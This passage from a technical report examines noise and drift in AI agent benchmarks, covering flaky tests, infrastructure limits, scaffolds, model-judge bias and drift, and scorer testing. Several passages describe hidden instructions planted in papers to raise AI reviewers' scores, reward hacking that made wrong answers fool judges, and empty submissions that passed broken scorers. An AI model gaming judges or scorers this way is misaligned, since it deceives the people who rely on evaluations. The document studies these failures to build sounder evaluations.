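Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran three models on SWE-bench Verified, ten times in each of 12 configurations. Within each configuration, the best and worst scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. Mistral's Devstral-2 averaged 63.5% in one configuration, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. The formula gives a total standard error of 2.2 points for one run at that pass rate, so only about a quarter of the variance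 came from rerunning. Averaging ten runs would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

The 2.2-point figure applies if the team wants to know how Devstral-2 would do on other tasks of the same kind. To find out whether the harness has changed since January, the team compares scores on the same 500 tasks, so task difficulty cancels out and only the 1.1-point figure matters. With one run on each date, the scores would have to differ by about 3 points before chance became an unlikely explanation, but 1 point would be enough with ten runs each.

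Comparing two different models task by task has a similar advantage, because a hard task tends to lower both scores. Wang calculates that two models scoring near 50% on HumanEval's 164 problems must differ by about 11 points to be distinguishable if the analysis ignores which problems each one solved. Comparing them problem by problem lowers this threshold to about 8 points, and also averaging over many runs lowers it to between 2 and 4.

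Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each word, and developers sometimes set it to zero to try to remove the variation. When Bjarnason and colleagues did this, the scores still varied, because rounding in the calculations and the way servers group requests can change the output. The setting also cut one model's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%, so it changed the ability being measured.

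Small differences can grow over a long task. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their text and then followed different strategies. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one agent's three attempts at the same task scored between 0 and 0.679 out of 1, even though the harness restored the same starting state each time.

### Flaky tests

The scorer can also vary, because a flaky test may fail a correct patch on one run and pass it on the next. In *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (2014), Luo, Hariri and colleagues studied 201 code changes that probably fixed such tests in 51 open-source projects. They identified the cause in 161. In 74 of these, the test did not wait properly for a result before using it. In 32, concurrent parts of a program interfered with each other, and in 19, the outcome depended on the order in which the tests ran.

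One test for HBase, a database, started a server, waited two seconds and checked that the server was online. It failed whenever the server took longer. The developers changed the test to wait up to three minutes for the server to respond. Tests whose results depend on the order they run in usually fail because an earlier test left something behind, much like the τ-bench scorer that left the reference solution in the database.

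More recent industry data show similar causes. Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026), in *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, analysed 559 reports of flaky tests that developers had fixed in SAP HANA, a large commercial database. Interference between simultaneous operations accounted for 23% and time limits for 16%. These shares are approximate because language models sorted most of the reports and sometimes disagreed with human labels. Developers had set the time limits for many tests close to the average running time. When SAP replaced these with one general limit in 2024, reports of timeouts fell sharply, which is separate evidence for the effect of time limits.

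Estimates of how common flaky tests are depend heavily on what researchers count. Luo, Hariri and colleagues attribute 4.56% of all test failures at Google to flaky tests, while *Cross-Project Flakiness* (2026) cites a Google figure of 84% for cases where a test went from passing to failing. The figures are compatible because a flaky test can go from passing to failing many times. A real bug causes that change only once, even if the test then fails hundreds of times before someone fixes the bug. Atlassian's *Taming test flakiness* reports that flaky tests caused up to 21% of failed builds (automated rounds of compiling and testing) on the main version of one of the software company's large products.

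*Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions* (Ge and Zhang, 2026) examined 4.9 million builds from 1,960 open-source Java projects. Of the builds that developers reran, 67.7% changed outcome even though the code was the same. Developers mostly rerun builds they already distrust, so this rate doesn't apply to builds in general. Known flaky builds make up only 0.7% of the total, but that is a minimum because most builds ran once.

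### The cost of rerunning until a pass

Many teams rerun a failed test and count it as passed if any attempt succeeds. Without reruns, flaky tests would reject a lot of correct work. If a program has 100 tests and each fails by accident 1% of the time, a correct program passes them all only 37% of the time. Allowing three attempts per test raises this to 99.99%.

The same policy lets intermittent faults through. If a fault makes a test fail half the time, the test will pass at least once in three attempts with probability 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. SAP reruns a failing test three times and accepts a single pass, according to *Do Test and Environmental Complexity Increase Flakiness?* (2024). In 2014, Google reran a failing test ten times under a similar rule. The table gives the chance that a fault gets through, assuming independent attempts.

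| How often the fault makes the test fail | One attempt | Three attempts | Four attempts (SAP) | Eleven attempts (Google, 2014) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 93.8% | 99.95% |
| 90% | 10% | 27.1% | 34.4% | 68.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of these faults are real defects in the product. Luo, Hariri and colleagues found that about a quarter of the fixes they studied changed the program, sometimes along with the test, and 94% of those corrected a bug in the program. Google warns that quarantining a flaky test (removing it from the checks that can block a release) could hide such a bug. Atlassian keeps running its quarantined tests, gives their owners a deadline for repairs, and restores a test once it has been stable for a set period.

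Immediate reruns don't help much if the cause, such as a network failure, lasts longer than the reruns. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry and Kapfhammer, 2025) found that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to groups that tended to fail together, averaging 13.5 tests per group. The main causes were network trouble and unstable outside software.

An evaluation team can do better by choosing the number of runs in advance and publishing how many passed. It can also run every test repeatedly on the reference solution before release, since Luo, Hariri and colleagues found that 78% of flaky tests were flaky when first written. Repeated runs will still miss some rare failures. *A Large-Scale Dynamic Characterization of Flaky Tests in Quantum Software* (2025) gives the chance of exposing a failure in *n* runs as 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the chance of failure in a single run. If a test fails once in 10,000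 runs, 1,000 runs would expose the failure only 9.5% of the time.

Giving the agent several attempts and counting any success raises the score in the same way. In experiments by Bjarnason and colleagues, one agent solved an average of 34.4% of tasks per attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time. If a report gives one of these numbers without saying how attempts were counted, readers can't tell whether the agent is fairly capable or unreliable.

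### Libraries, websites and machines

Even if nobody edits a harness, the software it installs can change. If it installs the latest version of a library, the environment it builds in June can differ from the one it built in January. A correct solution may then fail a test it used to pass. Ge and Zhang list problems finding and installing libraries, network problems, and flaky tests as the three most common types of flaky build failure.

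Datacurve's *DeepSWE* is a benchmark of 113 original software tasks in five programming languages. In June 2026, Datacurve released a revision that repaired dependency drift and removed flaky tests from some tasks. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026), the note on the revision, compares ten model configurations on both versions. Six scores rose and four fell, with changes from −3.8 to +9.1 points. The top models kept their order, but GPT-5.5 at medium effort went from 8 points behind GPT-5.4 at its highest effort to 2 points ahead of it.

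Many of the smaller changes could be due to chance. Gemini 3.5 Flash's 9.1-point rise is harder to attribute to chance because the margin between runs for its new score of 37% is only 2 points. But Datacurve also moved grading to a clean container and changed how agents submit their work, so the comparison can't show how much of the rise came from repairing the libraries.

Live websites cause drift that the harness's makers don't control, for example when a redesigned page breaks one of OSWorld's scorers. Download links also stop working, and security certificates and test accounts expire, which may make some tasks impossible to run. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks for two of its models because of infrastructure trouble. The models' scores on the full set could differ by up to 4.6 points, depending on how they would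 have done on the other 23 tasks.

The machine affects scores too. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) describes running one Claude model on Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six settings for computing resources. The strictest setting gave each container exactly the memory and processing power listed for its task and shut it down if it used more, even briefly. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of attempts under that setting to 0.5% under the most generous one, which had no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

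Fewer crashes explain only part of the increase. Raising the ceiling to three times the listed resources cut errors to 2.1%, but any change in success was within the noise, because most of the runs that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above that ceiling, errors fell by another 1.6 points while success rose by almost 4, because the extra resources were now helping the agent solve tasks. On one statistics task, some models began by installing a large set of Python libraries, which used up all the memory under a tight limit. Other models wrote the mathematics themselves and needed much less, so a change in memory can favour one model over another.

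The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the success rate by 1.54 points over 227 tasks with ten attempts each. Anthropic recommends that a benchmark specify both a guaranteed amount of resources and a higher shutdown limit. The two should be close enough that scores at each level differ only by noise. Anthropic also recommends being sceptical of leads under 3 points unless the set-ups match.

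When a harness sets a time limit, a slow machine or busy server can make a model fail a task it would otherwise pass. Datacurve stopped reporting running times because they depend too much on the machine and the load on the model's provider, but slowness can still affect the score. Epoch AI explains that DeepSWE counts a timeout as a failure but excludes provider errors, so a slow provider can lower a model's score even though an outage would not. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because of such slowdowns, but has not formally measured the effect.

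### Hosted models and the software around them

A company that serves a model over the internet can change the model, its default settings or the hardware without changing the name that customers use. A model judge that runs on such a service can therefore drift. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) left the temperature unset in several experiments in *An End-to-End Agent Auditing Engine*, so the models used the provider's default. If the provider changed that default, the same code would run the experiments under different conditions.

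An agent's results also depend on its scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions and tools and controls when the model stops. Some researchers call this an agent harness, though it is separate from the evaluation harness that scores the work. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks with a simple scaffold and 34.9% with one that had more features.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues built A²E, an engine that can pair any of nine scaffolds with any of 23 benchmarks. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, average correctness over the 23 benchmarks ranged from about 0.42 with the worst scaffold to 0.77 with the best. The researchers call this difference limited compared with the differences in planning and tool use, but 35 points is enough to reorder most leaderboards. The table gives the lowest and highest scaffold scores for two other models.

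| Benchmark | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (customer service) | 35.3% to 84.7% | 15.7% to 63.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 63.0% to 76.5% | 40.7% to 54.3% |
| DeepSearchQA (web research) | 56.4% to 58.1% | 5.8% to 38.5% |

Within each column, the scaffolds had the same tools, step limits and time limits. Some of the spread on Terminal-Bench may be chance, because the researchers used only 81 tasks. The τ-bench scores leave out some runs, so the scaffolds were not all scored on exactly the same tasks, but that is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap. An update to one scaffold would usually have a smaller effect than these differences between products. Still, a team that lets its scaffold update automatically can't assume that a higher score came from the model.

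Even a minor setting can differ within one experiment. A²E normally truncated tool output at 2,500 characters, but at 8,000 in runs that recovered unfinished τ-bench tasks.

### Running a frozen reference system

To pin a component is to fix its exact version. A team should pin the libraries, the container image, the scaffold and the model wherever it can, and record the temperature, resource limits and time limits. It then needs a way to detect whatever it failed to pin. One method is to run a frozen reference system, an agent that the team never updates, beside each new one:

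1. Choose a reference that passes some tasks and fails others. One that scores close to 0% or 100% has little room to move.
2. Run it about ten times while the harness is working well, and save its scores, its finished work and the variation between runs.
3. Whenever a new system arrives, run both systems on the same machines during the same hours, alternating between them.
4. Compare the reference's new results with its old ones, task by task as well as in total, since gains on some tasks can hide losses on others.
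5. If the reference has moved by more than chance would explain, attribute the movement to the harness or its surroundings, and look for the cause before publishing.

Suppose the reference averaged 63.5% over ten runs in January, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and averages 60% over ten runs in June. The standard error of the difference is 1.1 × √(2/10), or 0.5 points, so a fall of 3.5 points is very unlikely to be due to chance. A new agent that scores 66% in June is 6 points better than the reference under the same conditions, but would appear only 2.5 points better if compared with the January score.

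Adding 3.5 points to every June score is not a safe correction, because drift affects systems differently. Anthropic's memory limits hurt models that install large libraries, and the DeepSWE revision raised some scores while lowering others. Comparing the two agents' June scores with each other is sounder, but the harness may still have become harder for one agent than for the other. Two or three reference systems with different models and scaffolds would make such uneven drift easier to notice.

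Rescoring the saved patches helps to locate the fault. If the scorer now fails patches that it passed in January, the tests or their environment have probably changed. If the verdicts on the old patches are the same but the reference now produces worse patches, the cause is more likely a change in the agent's environment, such as less memory or a slower connection.

### What pinning cannot fix

Even with pinning, an agent's behavior can vary randomly between runs, live websites can change, and certificates can expire. Replacing a live website with a saved copy keeps the site fixed, but the test then measures how well the agent uses an old copy, which may become less like the real site over time.

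The provider of a hosted reference model may change it, so a shift in the model's score may not come from the harness. The model may also become unavailable. During the tests for DeepSWE v1.1, a US government directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5, and 73 of its 2,260 runs never finished. An open-weight model avoids both problems because teams can download it and run it on their own machines. Those machines will eventually need replacing, but a team can run the old and new ones side by side for a while to measure the difference.

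Pinning also preserves mistakes, such as the blind spot in the seaborn test, and a steady reference score won't reveal them. It also won't reveal contamination, because a newer model may have trained on the same tasks after the team froze the reference model.

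## Do model judges stay accurate?

A model judge can become less accurate even if its rubric stays the same. This can happen when the provider updates the judge, when the systems it grades improve or change style, or when developers train those systems to get higher scores from it. Freezing the judge prevents the first of these but not the other two.

### From answer to verdict

A rubric is a written list of what a good answer must do. The harness puts the task, the system's answer and the rubric into one prompt. The judge replies with a verdict, often with reasons, and a parser extracts the verdict. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compares three formats. A judge may pick the better of two answers, give one answer a number on a scale, or decide yes or no on each criterion separately, in which case the harness combines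 the decisions into a score. HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants, has 48,562 such criteria for 5,000 conversations.

The judge often has no reference solution, so unless it works out for itself whether an answer is right, it can only assess whether the answer looks right.

### Agreement with experts

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviews 13 medical studies in which judges agreed with experts on 66% to 96% of cases, with a median of 83%. These figures depend on how researchers define the expert answer. In one study, a judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51%.

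A judge that agrees closely with human raters on one system or criterion may not do so on others. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that a judge and trained annotators agreed on 95.4% of 3,864 rubric items, but one model, GLM-5, wrote all the answers. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a comparison of five judges with clinicians, in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria. The paper recommends checking each criterion separately, since a judge that recognises factual omissions may still miss unsafe advice.

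Model judges also tend to err toward leniency. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 answers. *Catching One in Five* (2026) found that a judge screening the work of agents handling customer transactions caught only about a fifth of the known failure patterns. If such a judge reports no failures, the true failure rate could still be high.

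*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports the largest comparison, with about 541,000 verdicts from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, a set of paired answers with human preferences, the judges matched the human choice 79% to 85% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the explanation Norman and colleagues give, accounts for only part of this gap. With three equally common labels (first answer, second answer, tie), 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The agreement figure leaves out pairs that humans called ties, so difficulty in recognising ties may explain much of the rest.

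A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the test. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on MT-Bench but was near the bottom on JudgeBench, where the labels record objective correctness. A team therefore needs to check a judge on the kind of task it will grade.

### Order, length, wording and authorship

A judge that repeats its verdicts reliably may be repeating a bias. In the tests by Norman and colleagues, Qwen 3 8B had the highest consistency on repetition, 0.992 out of 1, but also the strongest preference for an answer's position. When the researchers showed every pair in both orders, its choices were 19 points away from an even split between the first and second answers shown, compared with 0.2 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

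In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found that swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of verdicts from a small judge and 14.7% from MiniMax-M2.7, a much stronger one. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this bias, and a harness can record a tie when the verdict reverses.

Studies disagree about whether model judges favor longer answers. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's extra length and its chance of winning. Yang and colleagues added harmless filler to answers and measured a bias of about 13% for the MiniMax judges and 55% for the smallest judge. Deliberate padding may matter more than natural differences in length, and it is the greater concern if developers are trying to raise a score.

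The judge's instructions can change its verdict even when the rubric and the answer stay the same. *Context Over Content* (2026) reports an experiment with 18,240 verdicts in which some prompts said that low scores would lead to the graded model's retraining or retirement. In the worst case, detection of unsafe content fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 30%. The judge's written reasoning never mentioned the added sentence, so a person reading it would not have found the cause.

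Judges may also favour their own answers. Pombal and colleagues tested this with criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models. It still judged 97% of the coding criteria correctly, so high overall accuracy can hide a serious bias toward one system. On HealthBench, which has no objective answers, self-preference shifted scores by up to 10 points relative to a vote of five judges.

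The answer can also contain instructions to the judge. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) had 12 models review 898 scientific papers with and without an instruction hidden from human readers. The instruction often raised weak papers to scores that would normally mean acceptance, although its effect varied sharply between model families. A judge that resists such instructions may become vulnerable to them after an update.

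### What happens when the judge is updated

Developers may assume that a newer judge is stricter or more accurate. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested three updates by giving the old and new versions the same research proposals and rubric. Each update had a different effect:

| Update | Effect on the scores | Can a team convert old scores into new ones? |
|---|---|---|
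| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | More lenient overall, by about 0.3 standard deviations | On average, but not for individual proposals |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | Stricter on weak proposals, more lenient on strong ones | No, because the order changed |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 93% of proposals got the same score | No, because the scores no longer distinguish them |

The new Gemma judge separated sound proposals from flawed ones better than the old judge did, so the update may be an improvement. But a system graded before it can't be compared fairly with one graded after it. Mistral 3.2 still wrote specific comments about each proposal, so someone who read only the comments would have missed the problem.

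Zhang and Yang recommend making about 200 judge calls on labelled cases before switching judge models, to check whether the scores have bunched together, changed order or only shifted. A small set can still understate the change. When GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.4, 12.5% of verdicts on 48 labelled proposals crossed the pass mark, compared with 33% on a larger pool.

### What happens when the answers change

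*PromptOps* (2026) uses *judge drift* to mean that a fixed judge agrees less with human standards as the cases it grades change. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) produced this kind of drift in a controlled experiment. They trained judges on answers from older, weaker models to choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same model. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, every judge did worse on answers from newer, stronger models. Retraining on the newer answers helped. Because these judges were trained specifically for judging, the size of the drop may not apply to general-purpose models used as judges.

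Training a system against the judge can do much more damage. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school arithmetic, rewarding answers that the model itself judged correct. A separate program, not used in training, checked each final answer against the known solution. The share of answers the judge passed rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. Training had made the wrong answers more convincing, including to judges from other model families.

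Zhou kept accuracy low by not letting the model write out its working. When the model could reason normally, the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points, partly because there were fewer wrong answers to pass. The best remedy was to make the judge commit to its own answer before using the answer it had to grade, which cut false passes from 72% to 1% of wrong answers. This works for arithmetic because the judge can solve the problem and compare two numbers, but it would be much harder to apply to an essay or a medical conversation.

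### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows how often its judge makes each kind of mistake, it can correct the pass rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of correct work that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of faulty work that it fails. The observed passes are a mixture of deserved passes and false ones:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

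Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this formula to Rogan and Gladen (1978). Suppose a judge passes 70% of a system's answers, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%. The true rate is 0.50/0.75, or 66.7%. If specificity has fallen to 70%, the true rate is 0.40/0.65, or 61.5%, and a team that hasn't noticed the drop will overstate it by about five points. If the true rate instead stays at 66.7%, the same drop raises the observed rate from 70% to 73.3%, which can look like progress even though the system is no better.

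Estimating sensitivity and specificity requires cases that experts have labelled and the judge has also graded. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how uncertainty in those estimates carries over to the corrected rate. Their formula gives these approximate 95% margins for the example above, with half the labelled cases correct and half faulty:

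| Expert-labelled cases | Margin from the labels alone | Margin with a test set of 500 answers |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±10 points | ±12 points |
| 200 | ±5 points | ±7 points |
| 1,000 | ±2 points | ±6 points |

About 200 cases is a reasonable start for a rough estimate but too few to detect every important change. Only faulty cases count towards specificity, and a team would need about 290 of them in each of two separate samples to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in specificity from 80% to 70%. Re-scoring the same cases can take fewer, because differences between cases cancel out.

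The formula is also unreliable when the judge is poor. If sensitivity and specificity are both 60%, the denominator is 0.2, so a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable for such judges.

Using error rates from one set of answers to correct results from another is a more serious risk. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's error rates on 164 labelled pairs of review comments and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The labelled pairs all involved AI reviews, so the researchers had to assume the same rates held when both comments came from people.

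This assumption failed badly in Zhou's experiment. Before training, the judge passed about 96% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones, and the formula recovers the true accuracy of 21%. After training, the judge passed about 91% of wrong answers. Applying the earlier error rates would then give a corrected accuracy of about 92%, when the true figure was 20%.

### Checking the judge against new expert labels

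A team can detect changes in the judge by having it re-score a fixed set of expert-labelled answers. Since neither the answers nor the labels change, a lasting shift in the judge's agreement with the labels must come from the judge or its prompt. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) used this method to decide whether a falling score meant a worse product or a changed judge. In tests with real model outputs, it identified a change of judge model in all 60 runs and correctly attributed the effect of a stricter grading prompt to the judge in 110 of 120.

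Checking a judge frequently can cause false alarms. Li found that repeating an ordinary significance test after every new result raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences where nothing had changed. Li's alternative works like a series of bets that the judge has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets don't gain on average, and the chance that the starting stake ever grows twentyfold is at most 5%, however often the team looks. A monitor that tracks several criteria needs a threshold higher than twentyfold.

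A frozen set contains only old answers, so it can't show whether the judge is failing on new kinds. A newer judge may also recognize more of the set's items. Zhang and Yang found that the newer Qwen judge could identify 29% of their research proposals, compared with 12% for the older version. Recognition may come from prior exposure, so good results on a public labelled set could overstate a judge's accuracy on new work.

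The recurring check therefore also needs a fresh sample of current answers, labeled by experts who haven't seen the judge's verdicts. The sample should include answers that the judge passed, since those contain the false passes. If agreement falls on the frozen set, the team should look for a change in the judge. If agreement holds on the frozen set but falls on the fresh sample, the answers have probably become harder to grade, or the experts' standards have changed. Asking the experts to relabel some old cases helps to distinguish between the two.

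### Several judges with the same blind spot

Adding judges reduces error only to the extent that they make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Each item had labels from 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel of *k* judges is worth is approximately

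*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *φ* is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Here *φ* was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been unanimously wrong. Kohli deliberately included items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may reflect ambiguous questions.

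The panel was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 points. But a team needs labelled cases to identify the best judge, and a panel protects against the quirks of any one model. Pombal and colleagues found that a vote among five judges reduced self-preference without removing it.

Panels of judges offer little protection when training has targeted a weakness that all the judges share. Zhou required unanimous approval from judges from three model families, but the panel still passed 55% of the wrong answers after training. Asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. Yang and colleagues took five votes instead of one from a small judge, and its accuracy rose only from 46.3% to 48.2%.

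### Model judges or fixed tests

The main argument for model judges is that much useful work has no single correct output. No ordinary program can decide whether medical advice is clear and suitably cautious, and doctors can't review every answer from every new model. At the prices Li used, 10,000 short verdicts from a strong judge cost about $16. A model judge can also accept a correct answer in a form the makers of a fixed test didn't expect.

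A fixed test is better than a model judge when a program can check the requirement directly. It can run code instead of guessing from the code's appearance whether it works, and persuasive writing doesn't affect it. Its verdicts don't depend on a provider's updates, and outsiders can inspect its rules. It can still miss cases, as the seaborn test did, but its maintainers can add them and know exactly what changed.

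Many tasks need both tests and a model judge. A harness can run an agent's code against tests and use the judge only for qualities such as how clearly the agent explains its work. For work that only a judge can grade, the team can mix in similar tasks with known answers, which it keeps hidden from the judge and out of the system's training data. If the judge's pass rate on these tasks rises but the system doesn't get more of them right, any rise in the judge's other scores probably doesn't reflect better work either.

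## Would the scorer notice a failure?

A team can test a scorer by giving it work whose correct verdict the team already knows. This applies to software tests as much as to model judges. The simplest versions need only a few extra runs per task and can expose faults that thousands of ordinary runs don't reveal.

### Submissions with known answers

A scorer must fail an empty submission. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that did nothing on τ-bench passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that printed all the data it could find passed 40% and 9.6%. Some tasks only require a short string such as "4" somewhere in the reply, and a long enough reply will contain it. A good set of controls therefore also includes submissions that claim success, or recite the right answers, without doing the work.

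The reference solution must pass. *GateTruth* (Bhadra, 2026) found that one of the 50 reference designs in RTLLM, a benchmark that asks language models to design digital circuits, fails its own test.

A harness needs both controls, because a scorer that fails everything will still reject an empty submission, and a scorer that passes everything will still accept the reference. Bhadra's own harness used to fail every design if the hidden test files were missing, and it then reported that its tests had caught 11 out of 11 planted faults. It now counts faults only after the reference has passed.

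The scorer must also pass a correct solution that differs from the reference. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 177 patches judged correct, of which 45 differed from the developers' own patches, some by changing different parts of the code. This control takes more work because somebody has to write the second solution and confirm that it is correct. It would have revealed the fault in the CORE-Bench scorer that rejected "96.12".

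Another control is to send one task's reference solution, which the team already has, to a different task's scorer. Abrich (2026), in *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, tried 2,689 such mismatched pairs on two benchmarks of office and app work, and none passed.

These controls are practical on a large scale. *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?* (2026) examines the production archive of Terminal-Bench 3, which covers 639 scored tasks and includes runs of reference solutions and empty solutions. After the researchers set aside dishonest passes, there were 125 tasks that no agent passed. Records of the control runs are most useful for such tasks, because a task that no agent passes may be very hard or may have a broken reference solution.

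The faulty seaborn test would satisfy all of these controls because it fails the unrepaired program, passes the human fix, and would pass another correct fix. To find the fault, a tester needs a submission that is almost correct but still wrong.

### Planting faults in correct work

Mutation testing, which dates from the 1970s, produces almost-right work systematically:

1. Confirm that the scorer passes the reference solution.
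2. Copy the solution and introduce one small fault, such as a reversed comparison or a deleted line.
3. Run the scorer on the copy and record whether it fails.
4. Repeat with many different faults.

The result is the mutation score:

mutation score = planted faults detected / planted faults that a test could detect

Bhadra could run this procedure on 46 of the RTLLM designs. He had set a minimum score of 95% for his own benchmark, and the tests for 72% of these designs scored below that. The tests for three designs scored zero, and two of those three passed a circuit whose main output was inverted, giving 0 where it should give 1.

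Abrich altered the actions in agents' correct runs on AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps, and WorkArena, a set of tasks in business software. He left out a step, changed a value or added something nobody had requested. A separate check of the saved data established whether each change had made the outcome wrong.

Both scorers handled missing and incorrect work well. AppWorld's tests rejected all 168 such runs. WorkArena's rejected 84 of 93, and the other nine were harmless because the omitted field already held the right value by default.

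The scorers did much worse on unrequested changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent has to send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. If the agent sends one of the requests twice, the run still passes, because the tests match requests to people but don't count the requests. Runs with duplicates passed in all six tasks built from two templates. With a count added, the tests rejected all six faulty runs and still passed the six correct ones.

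On WorkArena, all 36 valid runs that filled in an extra field passed when the scorer ran once, after the agent had submitted the form. A script on the page was supposed to flag such changes, but submitting the form loads a new page, which clears the flag. Abrich designed the faults after reading the scorers' code, so the results show which errors the scorers can miss, but not how often agents make them.

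### Faults that change nothing

Some planted faults have no effect. If a loop counts up from zero in steps of one, changing its stopping condition from "equals ten" to "is at least ten" makes no difference. Software testers call such a change an equivalent mutant. No test can detect it, so it doesn't belong in the denominator of the mutation score. But no general method can identify every equivalent mutant, and a tester who wrongly excludes a fault may hide a gap in the tests.

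Bhadra made this mistake when he excluded 72 faults from his own benchmark because he had reasoned that they changed nothing. He reported that the tests for each of the 60 tasks detected at least 95% of the rest. When he ran the excluded faults, the tests caught 36 of them, which proved that those 36 did change something. The tests missed the other 36, and nobody knows how many of those change nothing. Counting them again reduced the number of tasks that reached 95% from 60 to 49.

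A second correction reduced it to 46. The harness had been crediting the tests with faults that only a separate mathematical check had caught, and with altered designs that did not compile. Bhadra also found that a busy computer can inflate the score, because a slow run may time out and count as a detected fault.

The safest way to handle undecided cases is to report a range. If a scorer detects 90 of 100 planted faults and nobody can classify the other ten, its mutation score is between 90% and 100%.

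### Planting faults in the scorer

A scorer is a program, so a tester can plant defects in it and see whether the team's checks detect them. Chen tested eight checks this way, five on the state of the environment and three known-answer controls.

| Check | What must hold |
|---|---|
| State: side effects | Scoring leaves the environment unchanged |
| State: repetition | Scoring twice gives the same verdict and leaves the same state |
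| State: order | The verdict does not depend on which run the scorer handles first |
| State: errors | If scoring fails part-way, the scorer restores the environment and reports the error |
| State: end of session | The environment still holds what the agent left, with no extra actions in the record |
| Control: no work | A run that does nothing, or only states the required answers, fails |
| Control: reference | The reference solution passes |
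| Control: alternative form | An accepted alternative spelling of an answer passes |

Chen planted seven classes of defect. Three involved restoring the environment: the scorer never restored the database, restored it only when scoring succeeded, or did not restore the record of actions. In the other four, the scorer passed everything, ignored the database, accepted only one exact form of an answer, or gave verdicts that depended on scoring order.

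Chen wrote 21 variants of these defects and planted each in three targets. The targets were the retail and airline parts of τ-bench and a small artificial benchmark. In six of the 63 combinations, Chen's probes could not distinguish the altered scorer from the original. The eight checks detected 54 of the other 57, and 56 of all 63. They raised no alarm on scorers without a planted defect. The retail and airline parts share their scoring code, so the experiment covers only two scoring programs.

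A simpler set of checks detected 34 of the 57. It compared the database and the list of actions before and after scoring, compared repeated verdicts, and ran basic known-answer controls. The full set detected 20 more by also testing scoring order, errors during scoring and alternative forms of an answer, but it took 1.7 to 1.8 times as long to run. Scoring the same run twice and comparing only the verdicts detected none of the 57.

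All three misses, one on each target, involved the same variant, a scorer that hides its own errors. One of Chen's checks triggers an error to see whether the scorer cleans up afterwards. This scorer hid the error, so the check reported that it did not apply.

Chen's checks also missed a defect in the original τ-bench scorer, which accepts a required number if it appears anywhere inside a longer one. If the right answer is 25, a reply of 125 passes. None of the eight checks submits a nearly right answer, so none could detect this.

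### The τ-bench state fault

One of the planted defects reproduced the real τ-bench fault. The scorer left the reference solution's data in the database, and when Chen's harness scored each run a second time, it gave the agent credit for that data. Chen demonstrated the fault with an agent that said goodbye and changed nothing but still passed the database check. Running an empty submission through the whole harness would have exposed the fault before the first real run. A single call to the scoring function would have missed it, because the fault does not affect the first verdict.

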